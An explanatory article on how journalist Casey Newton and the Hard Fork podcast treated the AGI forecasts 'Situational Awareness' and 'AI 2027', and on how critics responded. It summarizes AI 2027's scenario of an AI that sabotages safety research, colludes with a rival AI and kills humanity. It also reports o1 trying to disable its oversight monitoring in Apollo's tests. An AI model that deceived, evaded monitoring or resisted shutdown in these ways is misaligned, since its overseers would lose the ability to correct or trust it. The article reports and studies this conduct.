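# Casey Newton on AGI forecasts, including "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

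## Casey Newton and the two forecasts

Casey Newton is a technology journalist who founded the newsletter Platformer in 2020 and co-hosted *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast, for four years. Before founding Platformer, he was the longtime Silicon Valley editor of The Verge, a technology news site, where he covered social networks, content moderation and the labor practices of the big tech companies. According to his website, more than 200,000 people read Platformer each week.

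Newton and his co-host, Kevin Roose, pitched the podcast *Hard Fork* in 2021 expecting to cover cryptocurrency, as Newton recalled in *What was Hard Fork?* (2026). Crypto was already in decline when the show launched in fall 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later. For most of the run after that, Newton writes, the show was organized around understanding AI better, and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were regular guests. *Hard Fork* ended in September 2026, and Newton and Roose moved on to *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly show about AI that they make with NPR, the American public radio network.

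Two long forecasts from those years put human-level AI at around 2027. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote *Situational Awareness* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025). Both use a few terms that need explaining first.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human, but definitions vary. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, requires only that a system be about as capable as a human across a wide range of domains, while Aschenbrenner defines AGI by one particular job, discussed below. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. The best timelines give probabilities over dates, because a person who says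 "2027" may mean the single most likely year or the year by which the probability reaches 50%, and those can be far apart.

These systems are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which companies train on very large amounts of text. Researchers have found that the models improve predictably as computing power, data and model size grow. These patterns are called scaling laws, but they describe past results and are not guaranteed to continue.

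### "Situational Awareness": counting factors of ten

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated at nineteen as valedictorian, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says this was because he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which the company considered a leak. He released the 165-page "Situational Awareness" on 4 June 2024 and launched an investment fund for AGI alongside it, which gave him a financial stake in the forecast.

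Aschenbrenner makes the case for 2027 in the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two are a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM is roughly a factor of three. He counts how many OOMs separated GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from GPT-4 in 2023, and then asks how many more the industry will cover by the end of 2027.

The first factor is the computing power used to train leading models, which has grown by around 0.5 OOMs a year for about fifteen years, mostly because developers kept spending more. (Under Moore's law, computer chips improved by only 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade.) The second is better algorithms, which get the same result with less computing. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given level of performance fell by about 0.5 OOMs a year between 2012 and 2021, and the research group Epoch AI estimates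 a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. An algorithm that is ten times more efficient has the same effect as a computer ten times bigger, so Aschenbrenner adds the two factors together and calls the sum "effective compute."

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
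| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Change in use | raw model to chatbot | chatbot to agent |

Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000. The two yearly trends, at half an OOM each, add up to only four OOMs over four years. The fifth depends on computing power growing faster than its trend, which would take a training cluster costing more than $100 billion. Aschenbrenner thought this plausible and noted rumors that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning such a cluster.

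Aschenbrenner next translates growth in effective compute into growth in ability. He compares GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-schooler's. If a similar number of OOMs produces a similar jump, the models of 2027 should outperform people with PhDs. This is the weakest step in the argument because it links a measure of what goes into a model to an impression of what the model can do. Aschenbrenner himself calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed." In support, he cites tests on which models improved much faster than researchers expected. On MATH, a set of hard high-school competition problems, the best models went from about 5 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in mid-2022 and above 90 percent by 2024.

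In "Situational Awareness," Leopold Aschenbrenner leaves a third kind of gain out of his total because it is hard to measure. He calls it "unhobbling," which means removing obvious handicaps so that a model can use abilities it already has. He estimates that letting a model work through a problem step by step, instead of answering at once, helped it on math and reasoning more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would have. He also cites tests of GPT-4 on a set of agent tasks by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The raw model succeeded on 5 percent of them, the released version on 20 percent, and a version with better training and tools on nearly 40 percent.

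Much of this remained to be done in 2024. Models had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, and couldn't stay on track for longer than the equivalent of a few minutes' thought. Aschenbrenner estimates that a model then could make good use of hundreds of tokens (the word fragments in which it reads and writes) on a problem, and that millions of tokens, or four OOMs more thinking, would correspond to months of human work. In the board game Hex, researchers had found that extra thinking time can substitute for extra training at a fairly good rate. If language models behaved similarly, four OOMs of thinking would be worth about three OOMs of training, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Together, these changes would turn the chatbot into an agent, something like a remote employee who can take on a project and come back weeks later with the result.

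Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" to mean a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer." His confidence varies within the chapter. Near the start he calls such a system by 2027 "strikingly plausible," and near the end he writes that "we are on course" for it. He names ways the forecast could fail, above all a shortage of training text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a standard crawl of the web has only about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. He writes that progress would plateau without new methods, but he guesses that the labs will find them.

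Aschenbrenner's best argument for expecting AGI this decade may be in an addendum to the chapter. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, and he argues that guesses should be spread over orders of magnitude of compute rather than over decades. He says the industry is crossing more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s, a pace it cannot sustain once spending on chips approaches the limit of what the economy can support. AGI will therefore arrive soon if the threshold lies within that range, but could take a very long time if it lies beyond.

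The second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, explains why AGI defined as an automated AI researcher matters so much. Aschenbrenner estimates that by 2027 there would be enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and soon to run them at many times human speed. If this workforce made algorithmic progress only ten times faster, the rate would rise from 0.5 OOMs a year to 5. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would then repeat within a year, starting from systems already as good as expert researchers. The intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that follows once AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

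He considers limited computing power for experiments the most serious obstacle, since a million times more researchers would still share the same machines. He therefore claims a tenfold speedup rather than a millionfold one. He also allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which might delay the tenfold speedup to 2028 and superintelligence to the end of the decade.

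In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner turns to national security. He argues that superintelligence would decide the military balance between states, that private companies cannot keep Chinese spies from stealing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that a chief executive should not hold what amounts to a military command. He therefore expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, in which the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress pays trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site. He insists that this claim is "not normative, but descriptive," though a few pages later he recommends the project, calling it the only sane option available.

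### "AI 2027": a story with a model behind it

Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027," is another former OpenAI researcher. He runs the AI Futures Project, the small organization that produced the scenario. In an earlier scenario, written in 2021, he correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo and his colleagues offer that record as a reason to take the new scenario seriously. Among his colleagues, Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the team's material as a readable story. He volunteered part-time, as he explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

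They published it on 3 April 2025. It runs month by month and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, with a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent, close behind. The authors wrote it by asking over and over what would happen next, and they threw out many complete drafts. Behind the plot stands a forecast with four milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
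| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human engineer in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every intellectual task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best human researcher's | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task much better than the best human | December 2027 |

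The first date is based on a trend METR measured. The length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled human would need, doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that if the doubling keeps speeding up, by March 2027 AI could finish tasks that take a person years, with 80 percent reliability. They then adjust for the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real work. They say they are highly uncertain how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as a superhuman coder.

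The later dates come from a feedback loop. For each gap between milestones, "AI 2027" estimates how long human researchers would need to close it alone, then shortens the estimate according to how much AI speeds up the research. A gap of two years shrinks to about ten weeks if the work goes ten times faster. Closing each gap yields a better AI, which speeds up work on the next one. In the story, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster in early 2026, 3 times faster in January 2027, 4 times in March, 10 times by June, 25 times in August and 50 times in September, when the company makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

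"AI 2027" does limit this acceleration. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Progress in algorithms only quadruples, because experiments still need scarce computing power and the model still lacks "research taste," the ability to choose which experiments to run. Since algorithms account for only about half of all AI progress, the overall pace only doubles.

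The central problem in "AI 2027" is alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers intend. OpenBrain trains Agent-4, its superhuman researcher, mostly to succeed at hard tasks. It trains the system less on honesty, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process cannot distinguish true answers from convincing ones. Agent-4 develops its own goals. In September, the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their research, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo. A joint committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using the system, with DeepCent two months behind.

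In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which wins the trust of politicians and generals. The American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal without either government's knowledge, and in mid-2030 the resulting AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, shuts Agent-4 down and trains less capable models that reason in plain English, so that people can catch deception. Meanwhile, the president gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, and by April 2028 it has a superintelligence that does what it is told. Humanity survives and grows rich, but a small committee controls the AI, and "AI 2027" explicitly does not recommend this path.

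They also heavily qualify the dates. Their forecast through 2026 mostly extends existing trends, and they call it much less certain after that. The progress they place in 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The year in the title therefore doesn't reliably show what all five authors expected.

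Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" argues for a thesis, while "AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes one possible future in enough detail for others to dispute it. Aschenbrenner wants the American government to take charge, lock down the labs and beat China to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they hope to start a broad debate about how to steer toward a good future, and in their story, fear of losing to China leads the committee to keep a dangerous system running.

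## How Newton and Hard Fork presented the forecasts

### June 2024

Newton commented on "Situational Awareness" on 4 June 2024, the day Aschenbrenner released it, at the end of a column about something else. That day, thirteen people posted an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about AI's risks. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, helped organize the letter.

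In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Newton wrote that he naturally sympathized with people who warn about problems that haven't happened yet, but he found the group's charges thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint, in Roose's article for the Times, was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton acknowledged that the signers' agreements with OpenAI might explain the lack of detail. He also wrote that the AI safety argument had begun to feel "a bit tedious," because the harms from language models over the past year had been funnier than they were terrifying.

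Newton preferred Aschenbrenner's paper, which he thought gave a more complete view of the problem. He cautioned that its hypotheses "remain as untestable (for now) as they always have." Even so, he found it hard to read without concluding that AI companies should prioritize alignment research and that their employees should be free to talk about the risks they see.

Neither conclusion depends on AGI arriving by 2027. Newton didn't mention that date in the column, or the counting of OOMs, the government project or Aschenbrenner's investment fund, which is understandable in a same-day response to such a long paper. He did repeat a report that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says the company told him he was fired rather than warned because of a memo about security. Newton doesn't appear to have returned to the essay in any detail,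 so there is little evidence of what he thought of it.

Kokotajlo first appeared on *Hard Fork* three days after the column, in an episode he shared with Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. He had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, according to TIME, and when he resigned he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, which put about $2 million of equity at risk. The show notes for The New York Times' *A Conversation With Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada* (2024) describe an interview about why he took that risk and what he called OpenAI's reckless culture. The episode's reading list included the column, in which Newton complained that Kokotajlo had offered few specifics. Kokotajlo was more specific that August, when he told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 OpenAI staff working on AGI safety remained.

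### Introducing "AI 2027"

He returned ten months later as a forecaster, when Newton and Roose gave "AI 2027" the middle segment of the New York Times podcast episode *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama*, released on 11 April 2025, eight days after the scenario. Roose had already written about the scenario for the newspaper. Metacast's machine transcript of the episode has no speaker labels, so it is often unclear which host is talking.

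The hosts cited Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario essay, "What 2026 Looks Like," as the basis for his credibility. One of them said he "just got a lot of things right," so people who follow AI closely had paid attention when he announced a new report. They also mentioned Lifland's record in forecasting competitions.

The essay holds up well, though unevenly. Kokotajlo went through it year by year with an interviewer in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had written that by 2025 the excitement would shift from making models bigger to letting them run longer before answering and organizing them into "bureaucracies," his word for what people now call agent frameworks. He expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026 and hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots by then, an estimate that turned out to be too low.

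Kokotajlo was wrong about chips, expecting the shortage to ease in 2024 when it got worse. He also predicted a flood of AI propaganda that would split the internet into separate systems for liberals and conservatives. He told Collier he had "basically missed" on the propaganda, though he isn't sure how large the effect has been. Some of his correct predictions were off by a year or more. His co-author Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo had placed the American export controls on chips in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022.

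This record supports trusting him more on what people will build next with an existing technology, which he predicted well, than on factories and politics, where he did worse. He was modest about his timing, telling Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years." But "AI 2027" depends heavily on timing, and also on what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves, which an essay about chatbots and assistants could not test.

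The hosts told listeners that "AI 2027" would sound like science fiction, and one of them said "it is science fiction." They described it as a fictional narrative grounded in empirical predictions that people could check, and as a rigorous attempt to sketch the future even if it proved not fully accurate. They also said that some of what old films imagined about AI had since come true. A year earlier, Newton had complained that nobody could test Aschenbrenner's hypotheses. "AI 2027" is easier to test, at least in its early chapters, because it gives dates for the events it predicts.

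Kokotajlo gave Collier a better defense of the format. He conceded that a detailed story is much less likely to come true than a single claim, because each added detail is another chance to be wrong. But he said writing one forces the author to find out whether the steps fit together. A possibility that sounded crazy may turn out to make sense at each step, or the plot may have holes the author can't fix. A story also gives people who disagree something specific to argue about, instead of abstractions like "fast takeoff."

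One of the hosts then offered to bet that if they put the conversation in a time capsule and opened it in 2027, "a good number of things in that scenario" would have come true. The host didn't list the events, say how many would count as a win, or stake anything. The bet was also fairly safe, because the scenario's early chapters mostly extend existing trends, and a good number of their predictions could come true even if AI never became a superhuman coder.

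### Kokotajlo's numbers

When the hosts asked what he thought was "very likely" to happen in the next couple of years, Kokotajlo rejected the phrase and put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 50 percent. In "AI 2027," a system that can do all of AI research follows about six months later and speeds up progress in algorithms 25-fold, while computing power grows no faster than before. He repeated the scenario's caveat that this period could go five times slower or faster.

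The 50 percent is the probability of the first milestone only. The six months and the factor of 25 describe what happens after that milestone in one story. Kokotajlo must therefore have put the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027 below 50 percent, since the first milestone would have to be reached in time and the later steps would then have to go about as quickly as they do in the story. He said with more confidence that superintelligence would probably arrive by the end of the decade.

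One host suggested that once software can write itself, a company can put it to work building AI. Kokotajlo replied that the first coding agents might lack research taste, and that thousands of copies might also be bad at working together in a large organization. In the story, people direct the agents through the first half of 2027 while the company trains the agents in both skills.

The hosts asked whether that month's tariffs had changed the forecast. He said that if a trade war made computing 30 percent more expensive, companies might buy 30 percent less of it, which might slow research by 15 percent and push the milestones back by a few months. (On a fixed budget, that price increase would reduce purchases by about 23 percent.)

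AI 2027 lets readers choose between two endings. Kokotajlo told the hosts that the team wrote the "race" ending first because they thought it was the most likely outcome. The team found it depressing, and it left out much that they wanted to discuss. They would have liked to write a range of endings but had time for only one more.

His team also offered money to people who found errors, changed the authors' minds or wrote competing scenarios. Dozens of people had sent corrections within the first week, but he had made only one or two bets.

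### Four objections

When Roose called around for his article, a prominent AI researcher told him that the scenario had at first looked like an April Fool's joke. Some people didn't think a plot with Chinese spies, rogue models and superhuman coders was worth engaging with. "Go write your own damn scenario then," Kokotajlo replied. He predicted that any rival scenario would either seem normal, because its author assumed progress would stall, or seem just as outlandish in some other way.

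This is a good answer to anyone who accepts that superintelligence could arrive by 2030 but still expects the years around it to look ordinary. It gives researchers who doubt that premise no reason to change their minds. The reply also doesn't justify any particular plot twist, and it leaves out the possibility that AI keeps improving while businesses and governments take decades to absorb it.

The hosts then brought up listeners who assume that progress will stall, or who count on it so they can avoid thinking about the rest of the forecast. Kokotajlo said a stall was possible, and even reasonable to expect, but not the most likely outcome. He told doubters to read the literature, and one host replied that people listen to podcasts to avoid having to do that.

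He then described tests in which METR gives an AI system computer chips and eight hours to make progress on a research problem, then compares its results with human researchers' results. Based on the trend so far, he expected AI to manage such tasks alone within a year or two. For people who would rather defer to experts, he named Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who had read an early draft and recommended it as plausible.

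The METR results are evidence that AI progress isn't hitting a wall, because they measure work on research problems instead of recall of facts. But Kokotajlo went on to say that AI doing eight-hour tasks would "maybe" be the superhuman coder. "AI 2027" sets a much higher bar, since its systems of March 2027 can finish coding tasks that take a person years. Progress could stall after AI can do a day's work but before it can do a year's. His appeal to authority is weaker, because he admitted that some experts disagreed, and a scientist can call a scenario plausible without agreeing with its dates.

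David Autor, an economist at MIT, raised a more specific doubt in an email that one of the hosts (from context, Roose) read aloud. He described language models as a hugely powerful version of one important part of human thinking, and he thought that making that part stronger would not supply the missing parts. He didn't believe "that swimming faster and faster allows you to fly," though he expected humanity to reach AGI eventually.

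Kokotajlo said he agreed. The superhuman coder in his story is still broadly a language model, with far more training on long tasks, and he did not call it AGI. Several paradigm shifts come between this coder and superintelligence, and superhuman coders help researchers find them quickly.

That corrects a misreading of the scenario, which doesn't claim that today's models become superintelligent just by growing, but it answers only part of Autor's objection. If something basic is missing, someone has to discover it, and the scenario allows months for discoveries that might take decades. Faster coding would help much less if the hard part is knowing which experiments to run rather than running them. Kokotajlo acknowledged that the speedup at each milestone was uncertain and needed more research, and he referred listeners to the estimates on the project's website.

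Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on X that the project was "highly counterproductive." As the hosts summarized her view, a vivid account of a disaster with some hidden assumptions could make the disaster more likely. Kokotajlo said the team had worried about this since the first day. He gave the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AGI for longer than almost anyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once credited Yudkowsky in a tweet with drawing attention to the field. Kokotajlo thought such warnings might have brought AGI a little closer by encouraging people to invest in it.

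He was also afraid that someone might read the story as a guide to seizing power. He wanted something more democratic than the committee in the "slowdown" ending, and he feared an outright dictatorship.

He had decided to publish anyway, as "a gamble" that enough people would react well. The alternative was to keep quiet and hope the right people made the right decisions in private, which he considered "kind of doomed." That is a reason to take the risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. His own example supports Huang, and he didn't address the point about buried assumptions. But her objection is about the effects of publishing the forecast, and she could be right about those even if every date in it were correct.

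### Meta's benchmark

After the break, the hosts turned to Llama 4, Meta's new language model. It had debuted in second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard where volunteers vote between answers from two unnamed chatbots. The version ranked there differed from the one developers could download. Meta told Newton, who had spent the week on the story, that the ranked model was a "chat optimized version" that also happened to do well on the leaderboard. LM Arena changed its rules and said Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model.

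Newton (almost certainly the speaker here, since he had done the reporting) conceded that this could look like a fuss over nothing. He then cited what Kokotajlo had just told them about how powerful these systems would soon become, and said that his trust in Meta as an AI company had fallen dramatically. He asked what else a company might do if it would cheat on a leaderboard. He used the forecast much as he had used "Situational Awareness" in 2024, as a reason to ask more of AI companies now, and that argument would be just as strong if superhuman coders arrived in 2035.

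Neither host pointed out that the Llama story also raised a problem for the forecast. Kokotajlo had answered people who expected AI progress to stall by citing benchmarks, which he said used to be terrible and were getting much better. Later in the same episode, the hosts complained that models may have seen the test answers in training and that companies grade their own work, and one concluded that "we are just losing our ability to trust" such measurements. METR's tests are less exposed to this criticism than a popularity vote, because an outside organization runs them and they involve long tasks. The hosts could have asked Kokotajlo about this difference during the interview.

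As a more mundane test, Newton also wanted AI to handle the customer service email for his newsletter, such as requests for an invoice. He said it couldn't yet, and asked listeners not to write in about products that claimed to, because he had "been through this."

Kokotajlo returned in June 2026 for a live taping of the show with Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-writes the newsletter "AI as Normal Technology." With Kapoor there, the hosts did not have to relay the objections themselves this time. According to the notes for The New York Times' *‘Hard Fork’ Live, Part 3*, Kapoor expected AI to spread through society as other technologies have, while Kokotajlo still thought an unprecedented acceleration was "just around the corner."

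## Newton's case for taking the forecasts seriously, and his critics

Newton made his fullest case for taking very powerful AI seriously in December 2024, six months after "Situational Awareness" and four months before "AI 2027." He didn't mention Aschenbrenner in it, and he gave no date for AGI. He had been working toward the argument since early 2023.

### The 2023 columns

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause development of their most advanced systems. More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk. Newton backed them in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. He wrote that four months earlier, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he might have shrugged if asked how AI was progressing, because years of hype had produced few products that lived up to it.

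Newton discussed the letter's critics at some length. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had called it a "hot mess," partly because she thought talk of doom makes AI companies look more powerful than they are. Some of the people listed as signatories had never signed, and Musk, the institute's main funder, had AI plans of his own. Newton was persuaded anyway because of what he had seen while covering social networks. Lies had spread there faster than anyone could moderate them, and slowing posts down as they went viral had helped. He thought AI could also move faster than the government could respond, so a brief pause seemed a small thing to ask. He admitted he didn't know whether AI would cause the havoc some people predicted.

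In May, Newton asked in Platformer's *Why I'm having trouble covering AI* where a journalist should begin when informed people expect anything from "fully automated luxury communism" to the ruin of civilization. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had just left Google to speak about the risks, including mass unemployment and killer robots. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer, thought such fears were misplaced. A reporter who believes Hinton might mention the danger in every story, while one who believes Schmidhuber can write about products with a clear conscience. Newton wondered how he would feel about his cheerful 2022 piece on the image generator DALL-E if Hinton turned out to be right.

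Newton reached no firm conclusion, but he added a paragraph to Platformer's About page warning of "potentially existential" risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. It said that "fears of massive disruption may be justified, and require urgent attention." As the word "may" indicates, Newton was promising to pay attention to a possibility. He based the promise on how widely experts disagreed, which is as good a reason to doubt a short timeline as to believe one.

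### "The phony comforts of AI skepticism"

Newton published Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* on 5 December 2024, after attending the Curve, a conference in Berkeley for AI engineers, safety researchers and policy people. He came away thinking that AI's critics had split into two camps. Those outside the industry, who wrote about AI in newsletters and on social media, mostly held that it "is fake and sucks." Those who built or studied the systems thought it was real and dangerous, and Newton sided with them. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

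1. Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, is a real innovation.
2. It keeps improving, and people who judge it by its current failures miss this.
3. As it improves, it can do more harm as well as more good.
4. Nobody knows whether large language models will lead to superintelligence, and the scaling laws may continue to hold.
5. Therefore, people should spend some time planning for a world in which the scaling laws do hold.

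Newton used "real" to mean likely to sustain a large and profitable industry. ChatGPT then had 300 million weekly users. Technology companies planned to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Newton argued that investors sometimes misjudge a whole sector but are right on average. He relied most on a file of surprising uses he had collected over the year. An Australian bank said it had halved its customers' losses to scams. Researchers had used AI to detect tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice and to piece together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh.

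For the second premise, Newton used the example of Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, who had spent years publishing simple questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. GPT-2 was terrible at arithmetic, and GPT-3 proposed absurd solutions to everyday problems. GPT-4 answered the same questions correctly. Newton took his description of this pattern from Scott Alexander, later a co-author of "AI 2027". A critic finds a task that supposedly requires true intelligence, a bigger model does it, and the critic moves on to a harder one. Newton wrote that skeptics were "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while the people building it raised the ceiling.

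Newton's best evidence of danger came from tests of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the tests, and OpenAI reported the results. When the testers led o1 to believe that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal and that someone was monitoring it, it tried to disable the monitoring 5 percent of the time. Newton didn't think this was a reason to panic, since the model had been free to misbehave. Another of his examples is weaker. Amazon's security chief told The Wall Street Journal that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months, but that count doesn't show how much of the rise was due to AI.

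All of this was good evidence that generative AI was useful and improving in 2024, but someone could have accepted nearly every fact in the essay and still expected AGI in 2050. Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 depends on how fast effective compute will grow, how much ability each tenfold increase adds, and how much ability it takes to automate an AI researcher. "AI 2027" also depends on research accelerating sharply once AI systems do it. The number of people using a chatbot has almost no bearing on these questions. Investment is slightly more relevant, because some investors were betting on far better models, but it shows only what they expected.

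Newton didn't claim otherwise. He called o1 "another possible step toward building superintelligence," and his conclusion requires only that superintelligence be possible.

### The critics

Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He mainly objected that Newton had wrongly described him as believing that superintelligence might never arrive and that language models would soon fade like NFTs, the digital collectibles whose market collapsed. Marcus believes that AGI will come, though not soon, and thinks it will take new ideas, with language models as one tool among several.

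The complaint is mostly fair. Newton did concede that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly," and near the end of the essay he reported that Marcus expected powerful AI to arrive. But a careful reader could work out what Marcus thinks only by discounting what Newton had said about him earlier.

Marcus also suspected that several of the systems on Newton's list were special-purpose models that used generative AI only in part or not at all, although Newton had said that by "AI" he meant generative AI. Any such systems would be poor evidence about what happens when companies make language models bigger. GPT-4's success on Marcus's old questions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because he had published them and they had probably ended up in the training data. He told Newton that models often get the exact published examples right and then miss slight variations. A fair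 test would have used new questions of the same kind.

Newton also quoted his line that "babies double in size every month or two until they don't." This is a sensible warning about any forecast that extends a trend, including Aschenbrenner's, but it doesn't help predict when the growth will slow. Doctors know when babies stop doubling because they have observed many of them, and nobody had a comparable record for AI.

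In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, defended people who consider AI dangerous because it doesn't work as advertised. His example was ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and tells the police where it came from. In 2012 The New York Times covered the debate over whether ShotSpotter threatened privacy, a concern that assumes the system works. In 2024, after police departments had spent millions on it, the paper reported an audit that found it wasted New York officers' time.

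Karpf admitted that GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3 and that Newton had some reason to be frustrated with skeptics who wouldn't say so. But the optimists had been wrong too. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years, and Musk had been promising self-driving cars for about a decade. Karpf argues that such predictions are "load-bearing" because they bring in money and talent whether or not they come true, and nobody has to give the money back. He is therefore less willing to forgive a wrong prediction when the person who made it has more power.

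Karpf's rule applies differently to the two forecasts. Aschenbrenner's AGI investment fund gave him a motive to exaggerate, while Kokotajlo had risked his OpenAI equity to stay free to criticize the company. Neither fact shows whether their forecasts are correct.

The journalist Edward Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, was much harsher. He accused Newton of relying on press releases and product launches while ignoring the companies' finances, the harm their products already do and the politics of who benefits. Newton cited ChatGPT's popularity without asking why OpenAI offered it on those terms or how it fit into a business model. This omission is a weakness in an argument that defines "real" by profits, since a company can attract many users by selling at a loss. The criticism has less force against the forecasts, because a technology can lose money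 for years and still become very powerful.

Paris Marx, another tech critic, brought up Newton's own record in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*. In January 2024, Newton had told a crypto investor on *Hard Fork* that he deeply regretted trying to keep an open mind about crypto, because so much of what he wrote turned out to be irrelevant or was about things that lost people money. This is a fair point against anyone who argues that big investors are usually right.

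The most useful reply for judging the forecasts came from the educator Benjamin Riley, in Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*. He sorted the skeptics into eight groups, plus Marcus, who fits several. The skeptics include linguists, artists, teachers and scholars of technology and power. Riley asked whether each group thought AI was fake or sucked, and answered no for seven of them and "kind of" for the eighth, which he called the "neo-Luddite wing." When he pressed Newton to name skeptics besides Marcus, Newton named only Ed Zitron and the site Pivot to AI, both from that wing.

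The kind of critic Newton described did exist, then. Kelsey Piper made a similar complaint about Zitron in 2026, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, saying that he doubted so many things about AI at once that nobody could sort them by plausibility. But Newton's two camps leave out critics who already accept that AI is real, and their objections matter most to a timeline. Riley lists cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet, and says that many in their group think AGI is achievable, but not by giving language models more data and computing power. He also lists Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan, who consider AI powerful but not about to kill everyone.

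### Newton's answer

Within a week, Newton wrote a follow-up for paying Platformer subscribers, *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. He stood by his framing, according to Karpf. He also denied being ignorant of AI's drawbacks and pointed to his reporting on deepfakes, as Marx recounts. In a passage Marcus reproduced, Newton accused the skeptics of "a genuine lack of curiosity" about whether continued scaling would produce superintelligence.

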